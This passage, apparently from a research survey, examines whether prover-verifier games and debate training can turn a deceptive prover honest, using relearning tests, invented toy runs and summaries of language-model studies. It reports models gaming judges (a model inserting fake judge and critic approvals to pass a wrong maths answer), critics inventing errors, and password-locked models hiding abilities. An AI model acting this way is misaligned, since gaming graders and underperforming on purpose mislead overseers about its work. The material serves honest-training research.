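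This check needs a change for a prover that sends one message and sees nothing of the verifier beforehand, because swapping the verifier cannot affect that prover's behaviour until training resumes. Training against a gullible verifier will then teach even a fully honest prover to lie, since lying now earns more reward. The useful measurement is therefore how quickly the prover learns to lie.

After training, a lie may be rare but still easy to relearn. Researchers can test for this by briefly rewarding the lie in both the recovered prover and one that started honest, and counting the updates until it becomes common in each. If the recovered prover relearns the lie much faster, the earlier training probably suppressed the tendency to lie without removing it.

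In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a similar effect by training small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuning them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their output, but their internal representations of those rules lasted orders of magnitude longer.

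They then retrained the models on the full grammar. Before fine-tuning, half the rules in a model's output came from the set they later deleted, so they counted a level of the grammar as relearned when that share reached 45%. If retraining began before the representations had faded, the models relearned the three higher levels faster than a new network could learn them. The lowest level was an exception because a new network learned it in very few steps, while a fine-tuned one first had to undo the suppression. The relearning results come from a single seed, and the fine-tuning used examples instead of rewards. Still, the exception suggests that the test may miss a very simple lie, such as always sending a blank, because any prover can learn it quickly.

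The two provers must also lie equally often when the test begins. For a prover with a single score, the formula for escape times applies to relearning the lie as well as to learning honesty. If a recovered prover lies once in 1,000 plays and the honest-start prover once in 10,000, the recovered prover will relearn the lie about ten times faster, even though a single score holds no other trace of its past. If the provers still relearn at different speeds once their lying rates match, that is evidence that the network has kept some of the old habit.

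A mismatch in the other direction can hide a habit. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, taught two small language models the birth cities of invented people and then made them unlearn some of the cities. Every model that had unlearned a city gave it a much lower probability than a model that had never learned it. A prover trained out of a lie might similarly tell it less often than a prover that started honest, and would then relearn it more slowly.

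Kaleem also tested whether relearning can detect knowledge that is certainly present. Some models unlearned the cities with their lower layers frozen, so those layers still encoded the facts. The models' answers separated them from never-taught models at only 51% to 58%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Relearning separated them at 65% to 80%. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to a network's internal activations, also worked.

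But the two internal checks gave different results for models trained with ordinary unlearning methods. Probes found about as little in these models as in never-taught ones, yet these models relearned the facts faster. A recovery experiment should therefore report both checks, and should not dismiss fast relearning because the probe result is clean.

The outcome can also depend on the task. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with ones retrained without the forgotten images. After brief relearning, the unlearned generators recovered less than the retrained ones on handwritten digits but more on photographs of faces. Relearning must take enough steps for the test to show a difference. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), direct training brought back a suppressed secret in one to three steps, compared with two for the unedited model. A smaller learning rate would spread the relearning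 over more steps and make differences easier to see.

### Why a run failed

Low honesty at the end of a run has several possible causes, and they call for different responses. The players may be stuck at a pooling equilibrium, the prover may still be moving away from its deceptive start, or both players may be cycling. The players may also have correctly learned a game whose best play is dishonest.

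| Cause | Prover's exploitability | Measurement that identifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling equilibrium | Near zero | The payoff gap becomes positive with the verifier from a successful honest-start run |
| Still escaping | High | The odds of honesty keep rising |
| Cycling | Rises and falls | The two players' exploitabilities peak at different times |
| Dishonest best play | Near zero | A search finds that the best lie earns more than the truth, and honest starts also end in lying |

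A prover can be escaping while its honesty still looks like zero on an ordinary plot. Under the earlier formula for escape times, 1 divided by the prover's honesty falls at a nearly constant rate while honesty is low. A prover whose honesty has risen from 0.0001 to 0.0002 has cut that number from 10,000 to 5,000, so it is about halfway through the time it needs to reach even odds. If the odds are not rising, the experimenter should count the honest moves in the training batches, since there may be none.

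Exploitability is near zero in both pooling and dishonest best play, so it cannot distinguish them, but the honest-start control can. If that run stays honest, an honest equilibrium is available, and pairing the run's verifier with the failed prover should make honesty earn more reward than lying. If the honest start also drifts into lying, the rules may reward the lie, and a search for the best play can confirm it. In image debates, the experimenter should run this search separately for each image, since the honest debater may win on some and lose on others.

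*ApproxED* (2023) describes earlier methods for finding equilibria as usually cycling or diverging. In the earlier game between a solver and an auditor, the equilibrium is 80% good behaviour and 30% checking. If the auditor checks 40% of the time while the solver stays at 80%, the solver could gain 0.02 by always behaving well, and the auditor has nothing to gain by changing. If the solver later behaves well 90% of the time and the auditor is back at 30%, the solver has nothing to gain, but the auditor could gain 0.03 by never checking. The sign of cycling is that the incentive to change keeps passing from one player to the other, even though average honesty over the whole cycle stays near 80%.

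### Three invented runs

The results below are invented. All three runs use the picture game, last for the same number of updates, and give the prover 1 for each acceptance and the verifier 1 for each correct decision.

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Frozen, accepts only a cross | Frozen, accepts only a cross | Learning, now rejects everything |
| Honesty at the start | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
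| Honesty at the end | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| Verifier's accuracy | 99.99% | 60.01% | 60% |
| Accuracy with messages removed | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Prover's exploitability | 0.0001 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Verifier's exploitability | 0 | 0 | 0.00004 |
| Payoff gap when there is a cross | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Payoff gap with a verifier that checks | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Time to relearn hiding, relative to an honest start with the same rate of hiding | 0.2 | Not tested | Not tested |
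| Verdict | False recovery: the habit is suppressed | Still escaping | Stuck near pooling |

Run A looks completely successful before the relearning test, but in that test the prover returns to hiding crosses in a fifth of the time the control takes. The run would count as recovered if the two times had been about equal and a probe had also found no trace of the habit.

Runs B and C have almost the same honesty and accuracy, but B's prover could gain 0.40 per picture by pointing to every cross. If B's prover has a single score and follows the plain gradient, it needs about as many more updates as it has already had to reach even odds. More updates are unlikely to help run C, because its prover earns nothing whatever it sends. The experimenter should restart run C with a verifier that accepts crosses.

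## What carries over to language models

A result from a toy game applies to language models only if the conditions behind it hold for them too. Experiments with language models have tested three of these conditions:

- Ordinary training finds the honest equilibrium when the game rewards honesty.
- The verifier can learn to check what the prover sends.
- The prover makes the honest move often enough for training to reward it.

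Four more hold in a toy game because the experimenter builds them in, and they fail for language models:

- The experimenter can list every lie.
- The prover has no habits except those the experimenter gave it.
- The prover does not know that it is in training.
- The experimenter can find every mistake the judge makes.

### Is a correct reward enough?

Guan and Hou trained language models on prover-estimator debate, in which a prover splits a claim into smaller ones and an estimator judges how likely each is to be true. They used multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was right and ended at a claim simple enough to check. Both players were copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an instruction-following model with about a billion parameters. Neither had learned to deceive, so the experiment tests convergence,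 not recovery from a deceptive start.

Training ran for up to 100 iterations. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% with no clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its policy barely moved from the original model. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters showed no clear learning either, although the larger one trained for four days.

The prover hardly moved, so it did not converge to degenerate or uninformative play, which is how Guan and Hou describe the result. They themselves write that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. They did not measure how much the prover could have gained from a better strategy, so it is unclear from the results whether it was stuck or still learning very slowly.

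Several features of the experiment could explain the lack of progress. The prover updated its policy only every fifth iteration, or 20 times in 100 iterations, and was penalized for moving away from the original model. The reward rule followed the theory, but other language models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, checked the final claims, and the resulting rewards were too noisy and too weakly related to correctness to be a good guide to honest play. The prover also often produced smaller claims that had little to do with the original one.

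Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and would not disappear with scale. But they list model size and shallow debates among their limitations, and a single run of 120 iterations with the 8-billion-parameter model cannot settle the question. They also did not measure obfuscation, the problem this form of debate is meant to solve.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, from August 2026, had more success with a simpler debate and stronger models. Reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting a judge's mistakes instead of doing the task well. In the baseline, a model solves a competition-style maths problem and a judge decides whether the final answer is right. In the debate, a critic argues that the solution is wrong before the judge decides.

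One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned to play both the answering debater and the critic. Its earlier supervised fine-tuning did not include deception. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen and never saw the true answers. It voted eight times on each solution. The answering debater's reward was its share of the votes, and the critic received the rest. On its own, the judge solved about 66% of the problems. The model in training started slightly below that and soon passed it.

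| Source of the reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a critic | 4 | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and training on the true answers. The gain in peak accuracy was only two points, and the experimenters acknowledge overstating its statistical certainty by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

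The larger difference came after the peak. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary types whichever is on top. Letter 8 is done by lunchtime, and the model has to count the possible typing orders for the rest. It assumed that letter 9 would always come next and answered 128 instead of 704. It then added imagined comments from the critic and the judge approving its reasoning, and the real judge accepted the answer. With a real critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, and the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer.

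To see whether the players had settled, the experimenters matched each debater with opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. The answering debater appeared to stop improving about 40% of the way through training, and the critic somewhat sooner, with no clear sign of cycling. In their safety case, Buhl and colleagues ask for evidence that training has settled, and these matches are a practical way to collect it.

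The critic's behaviour is a reason for caution. Without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms, which the judge favoured, and it won on almost every problem. The experimenters therefore penalised criticisms longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They think debate training without some such restriction will probably end with a player exploiting the judge. Even with the limit, the critic raised petty objections to correct solutions. Its usual instructions were to confirm them, but it earned reward only when the judge voted against the answer. Training overrode the instructions, which shows that a game's rewards can remove honest behaviour as well as deceptive behaviour.

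The two studies differ in model, task, debate format and amount of training, so comparing them cannot show why only one succeeded. One likely reason is that the Gemini model could already solve many of the problems, while the Llama model rarely produced a sensible set of smaller claims. In terms of the toy games, the Gemini model already made good moves often, while the Llama model almost never did.

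### A deceptive start set by instructions

The Gemini experiments also include a deceptive start. The experimenters instructed the answering debater to solve each problem in private, then present a convincing solution with a hidden mistake that led to a wrong answer. They trained it on the usual rewards, with the instructions still in place. Its accuracy began much lower than usual but rose to a peak similar to the usual one, and its later solutions looked the same as those of a model without the instructions.

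The model also recovered without a critic, so the critic was not necessary. But when the judge was weaker and there was no critic, the recovery did not last. The model seems to have learned to ignore its instructions in about the first 20% of training, and then to exploit the judge. An experimenter who stopped training at the peak would have reported a successful recovery, although the model was about to become dishonest in another way.

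The experimenters also gave both debaters misleading instructions, again with the weaker judge. The answering debater still reached about its usual accuracy, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing it. The critic's behavior is consistent with its incentives, since it is rewarded whenever an invented error loses the answering debater votes. The result suggests that one debater can recover while the other stays deceptive, at least when the deception comes from instructions.

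Instructing a model to deceive is a mild form of deceptive start because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The model found correct answers fairly quickly during training, so its starting honesty was probably well above zero. The experimenters leave learned deception to future work, but Brown, Kirch and colleagues trained false answers into their models before debate training.

### Can the verifier learn to check?

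Hammond and Adam-Day tested this on computer code as well as graphs. They took 4,877 programming problems, each with a correct Python program, and used GPT-4o-mini to make a second version with a subtle bug. The typical bug changed only seven characters. GPT-4o played the prover, and GPT-4o-mini played the verifier, which had to decide whether a program was correct. Both began as ordinary models, but the prover had instructions to argue for an assigned verdict whether or not it was true.

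The players learned by expert iteration, which means fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts. After eight rounds, the verifier was more accurate under every protocol than a verifier trained alone. The largest gains, around 11%, came when it could question one prover, or two provers on the same side. Learning to check may not explain all of this benefit, because the verifier already did better with a prover's help before training.

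The training method also put some verifiers at a disadvantage. It counted a verifier's attempt as successful only if the verdict was right. The lone verifier and the one in debate started out accepting too few programs, so they had few correct acceptances to learn from and came to accept even fewer. A verifier in the erasure channel can fail similarly if it learns only from rewards for its own guesses.

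Hammond and Adam-Day then replaced the verifier's verdict with the true one in a share of the training examples that fell from 80% to zero. Under every protocol, this reduced the share of programs that the verifier got wrong in all ten of its tries. It also made the lone verifier much more accurate, so part of the original advantage of using a prover may have come from a training method that limited the lone verifier's accuracy. The experiment shows that verifiers can improve at checking, but it does not test whether provers become honest, because the prover always argued for an assigned verdict.

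Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) varied the size of the verifier in an earlier experiment, reported in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a prover from the GPT-4 family on school maths, after lightly fine-tuning it on ordinary mathematical text. They instructed it to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a sneaky prover for incorrect solutions that did. In each round, they used the true answers to train a new verifier on solutions from earlier provers. They then reset the prover to its original parameters and trained it against that verifier.

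When the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute, the sneaky prover needed more and more training over the rounds to fool it. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the provers were weak. With a verifier as large as the prover, later verifiers were no harder to fool than earlier ones. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself, but they cannot rule out badly chosen settings as the cause. In the graph experiment, too, a trained prover helped medium-sized verifiers most.

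Kirchner and colleagues also trained new sneaky provers to attack the finished verifiers. When the verifier was a hundredth of the prover's size, no attack on any verifier after the first succeeded within 8,000 steps. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until the last round or close to it. These tests show that successful lies became harder to find, but no test could cover every possible lie.

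People given 45 seconds to check each solution became better at judging the helpful prover's work as the provers' training went on. They became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The training may therefore make deceptive solutions more convincing as well as making honest ones clearer.

The experiment also shows that a reward can satisfy an equilibrium theorem and still work poorly in training. The theorem of Kirchner and colleagues requires any solution that fits the prover's role to earn more than any that does not. They tried such a reward, but the sneaky prover did not consistently need more training to succeed in later rounds. A different reward worked better, even though it gave −1 to any solution that the verifier found less convincing than average, including correct solutions from the helpful prover.

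Two years later, some work still used instructions to make a model deceive. The baseline in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* gives its sneaky prover the true answer, then tells it to make an incorrect solution look convincing. The game rewards the sneaky prover for deceiving, so it has no incentive to become honest.

### Does the model ever try the honest move?

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) tested whether training could bring back good answers that a model rarely gives. They first taught models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to train the models to give the good answers without the password. The bad start was in the models' parameters, whereas in the other experiments it came from deceptive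 instructions. However, these models withheld a skill and did not try to mislead a judge.

In the main experiments with rewards, models with 7 billion parameters imitated Pythia-1B, which has about a billion. The experimenters rewarded answers that an automatic check marked as correct. The models recovered most of their hidden ability to write code and explain bugs. They did worse on competition maths, which Pythia-1B is very bad at, because models imitating it seldom produced a correct answer to reward. A model that had learned to write random text did not recover at all.

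With one of the training methods, much can depend on the first success. In each of 50 rounds, the model attempted 640 problems, and the experimenters fine-tuned it on the best 64 attempts. If the model solves one problem in 20, a round produces about 32 correct attempts, so half of the training examples are correct. If it solves one in 10,000, only about 6% of rounds contain a correct attempt, and in the other rounds it trains on 64 wrong ones.

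Over all 50 rounds, a model with that success rate has about a 96% chance of solving at least one problem. That solution would be one of 64 training examples. If the model learned to produce solutions in the same proportion, it would solve about ten problems in the next round, and progress could be fast after that. This calculation assumes that all problems are equally hard and that one solution helps with the others, which may not be true. But it suggests that most of the training time would pass before the first success, much as it does with natural gradient in the toy game.

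Correct demonstrations worked faster than rewards. For tasks with long answers, a single demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance, and demonstrations from one subject usually helped with others. This suggests the ability was easy to reach, though it does not count as recovery under a game's own rewards. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a real model with a hidden ability might never show enough of it for rewards to work. A study from April 2026 found that language models can be made to resist reinforcement learning of this kind.

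The table compares the starting points of the models in these experiments.

| Experiment | Model in the prover's or debater's place | Judge or verifier | How the model started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and Hou | Llama, 1 to 8 billion parameters | Estimator from the same base model, trained | Ordinary |
| *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, main runs | Similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, frozen | Ordinary |
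| The same study, deceptive runs | Similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, frozen | Instructions to give wrong answers |
| Hammond and Adam-Day | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini, trained | Instructions to argue for a set verdict |
| Kirchner and colleagues | GPT-4 family | Usually much smaller, same family, trained | Instructions to be helpful or sneaky |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | Automatic check | Trained to hide an ability |

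Only the last of these models had learned its bad behaviour before the test began, and it faced no opponent or judge that it could fool.

### What toy games leave out

The other four differences are harder to test. Experiments show some of their effects, but what they would do to recovery is mostly inference.

Nobody can list every misleading argument that a language model might make. In the Gemini experiments, models impersonated the judge, declared problems faulty and invented quotations from each other's work. An experimenter listing possible lies in advance would probably have missed some of these. A larger choice of lies makes recovery harder to confirm. It should also make recovery itself harder, because a model whose first lie fails may find another that works before it tries the truth.

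Honest habits from pretraining should make recovery easier. Language models learn from large amounts of text in which people solve problems correctly, so their starting honesty is unlikely to be close to zero unless someone has trained it down. Their words also have meanings before the game begins, so a verifier does not have to learn from scratch what a proof looks like. This should make a pooling equilibrium less likely. The quick recovery from deceptive instructions and the effect of a single demonstration on password-locked models both fit this account.

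The same habits may make laboratory results look too favourable. Greenblatt and colleagues compared two kinds of small transformer, each with 18 million parameters. One kind learned a skill and then learned to hide it, while the other learned to hide it from the beginning. Unlocking the skill took two to four times as much data in the second kind. The researchers unlocked it by training on demonstrations, so the figure may not apply to training on rewards. Still, deception added to a finished model may be easier to remove than deception that developed along with the model's other skills.

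A model's knowledge of how training works could help or hinder its recovery. The model could avoid honest answers on purpose, as in exploration hacking, or it could be honest only during training, which would look like recovery. But a model that understands what the judge rewards does not have to discover the honest move by chance. In the typing problem, the model wrote that its reasoning had to be easy to follow if it was "to be rewarded", though it was arguing for a wrong answer.

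Unknown errors in the judge will usually hinder recovery. Random errors reduce the reward for honesty and therefore slow recovery, while errors that a model can predict may make the reward for a lie higher than the reward for the truth. An experimenter can calculate where this happens with a toy judge, but when the judge is a language model, they can measure it only on questions whose answers they know.

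Tricks that work on the judge may also carry over to new problems more easily than skill does. In the Gemini experiments, the gap between rewards on practice problems and on new ones was much smaller with the judge than with the true answers. The experimenters suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses on many problems, whereas a mathematical method helps with only a few. If so, nearly every batch rewards the same trick, but the part of the skill that is rewarded changes from batch to batch.

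Persuading the judge of the truth was also difficult. The experimenters used the true answers to train a critic. It learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they rewarded it for correct classifications, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict. They suspect that the judge was too noisy or too stubborn. Either problem would have made it hard for an honest critic to earn the reward that the theory predicts.

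### Experiments between toy games and language models

Intermediate experiments could add these complications one at a time. The designs below are untested proposals, apart from the order of work that Guan and Hou suggest.

The small transformers of Greenblatt and colleagues are a good starting point. Their task has 32 simple functions, each of which turns four digits into four others. Given two functions and the digits 1618, a model might write 0907 after the first and 0079 after the second. The experimenter could turn this into a prover-verifier game by adding a verifier that recalculates one step chosen at random. Honest work always passes, but a false final answer needs at least one false step. A lie with only one false step passes half the time when there are two steps and 90% of the time when there are ten. The experimenter could train one model to deceive from the start and another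 to deceive after it had learned the task, then match their levels of honesty before recovery begins. The difference in their recovery times would show how much it matters when a model learned to deceive.

The greatest-common-divisor task, whose answers can be checked exactly, could isolate the effect of pretraining. An experimenter could train a model of the same size and design as a pretrained model with about a billion parameters, but on arithmetic alone, then train both to give false divisors equally often. If the pretrained model recovered faster, the reason would probably be its wider knowledge or its existing tendency to answer honestly.

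A graph comparison game could test whether persuasive wording affects recovery from a deceptive start. The prover would claim in ordinary language that two graphs are isomorphic and include a relabelling of the vertices as proof. In one set of runs, a program would check only the relabelling, and in the other, a language model would read the whole message and decide whether to accept the claim. The prover could write the same messages in both, but the wording could sway only the language model. If deceptive provers recovered only when the program checked their claims, the language model's errors would probably explain why the others did not recover.

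An experimenter could also plant a flaw in the checking program, such as accepting any message that contains a certain phrase. The honest answer would still be available, but the phrase would earn the same reward with less work. The experimenter could then add an opponent that can point out the missing proof, and make the program check the relabelling whenever the opponent does so. This would test whether debate removes the benefit of exploiting a judge's error. The size of this flaw would be known, unlike that of the verbosity bias in the Gemini experiments.

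The experimenter could test how knowledge of training affects recovery by telling the model in some runs, but not others, that it is being trained and what earns reward. Both sets of runs would need the same rewards and starting level of honesty. Faster recovery with the information would suggest that the model uses it to find the honest move. Slower recovery would be a warning sign, although a small model may not understand the information well enough to use it either way.

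For prover-estimator debate, Guan and Hou propose testing in stages. They would first use final claims that a program can check exactly, to remove noise from the rewards. They would then measure whether the prover's smaller claims make sense, train the estimator on a cleaned set of them, and freeze it while they test a more restricted format for claims. The two players would learn together only after that. If learning broke down at one stage, the experimenter would know which assumption to examine, which was not possible in the original experiment.

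The most direct next step is to repeat the Gemini experiment with the deception trained into the model's parameters instead of written in its instructions. Experimenters could fine-tune one copy of the model to give convincing wrong answers, instruct another to do so, and adjust both until they start out equally accurate. They should then train each copy with and without a critic. If the fine-tuned copy recovered much more slowly, the result from instructions would be a poor guide to learned deception. If it recovered only with a critic, that would be the first good evidence that debate itself, and not just reward from a reasonably accurate judge, can make a deceptive model honest.
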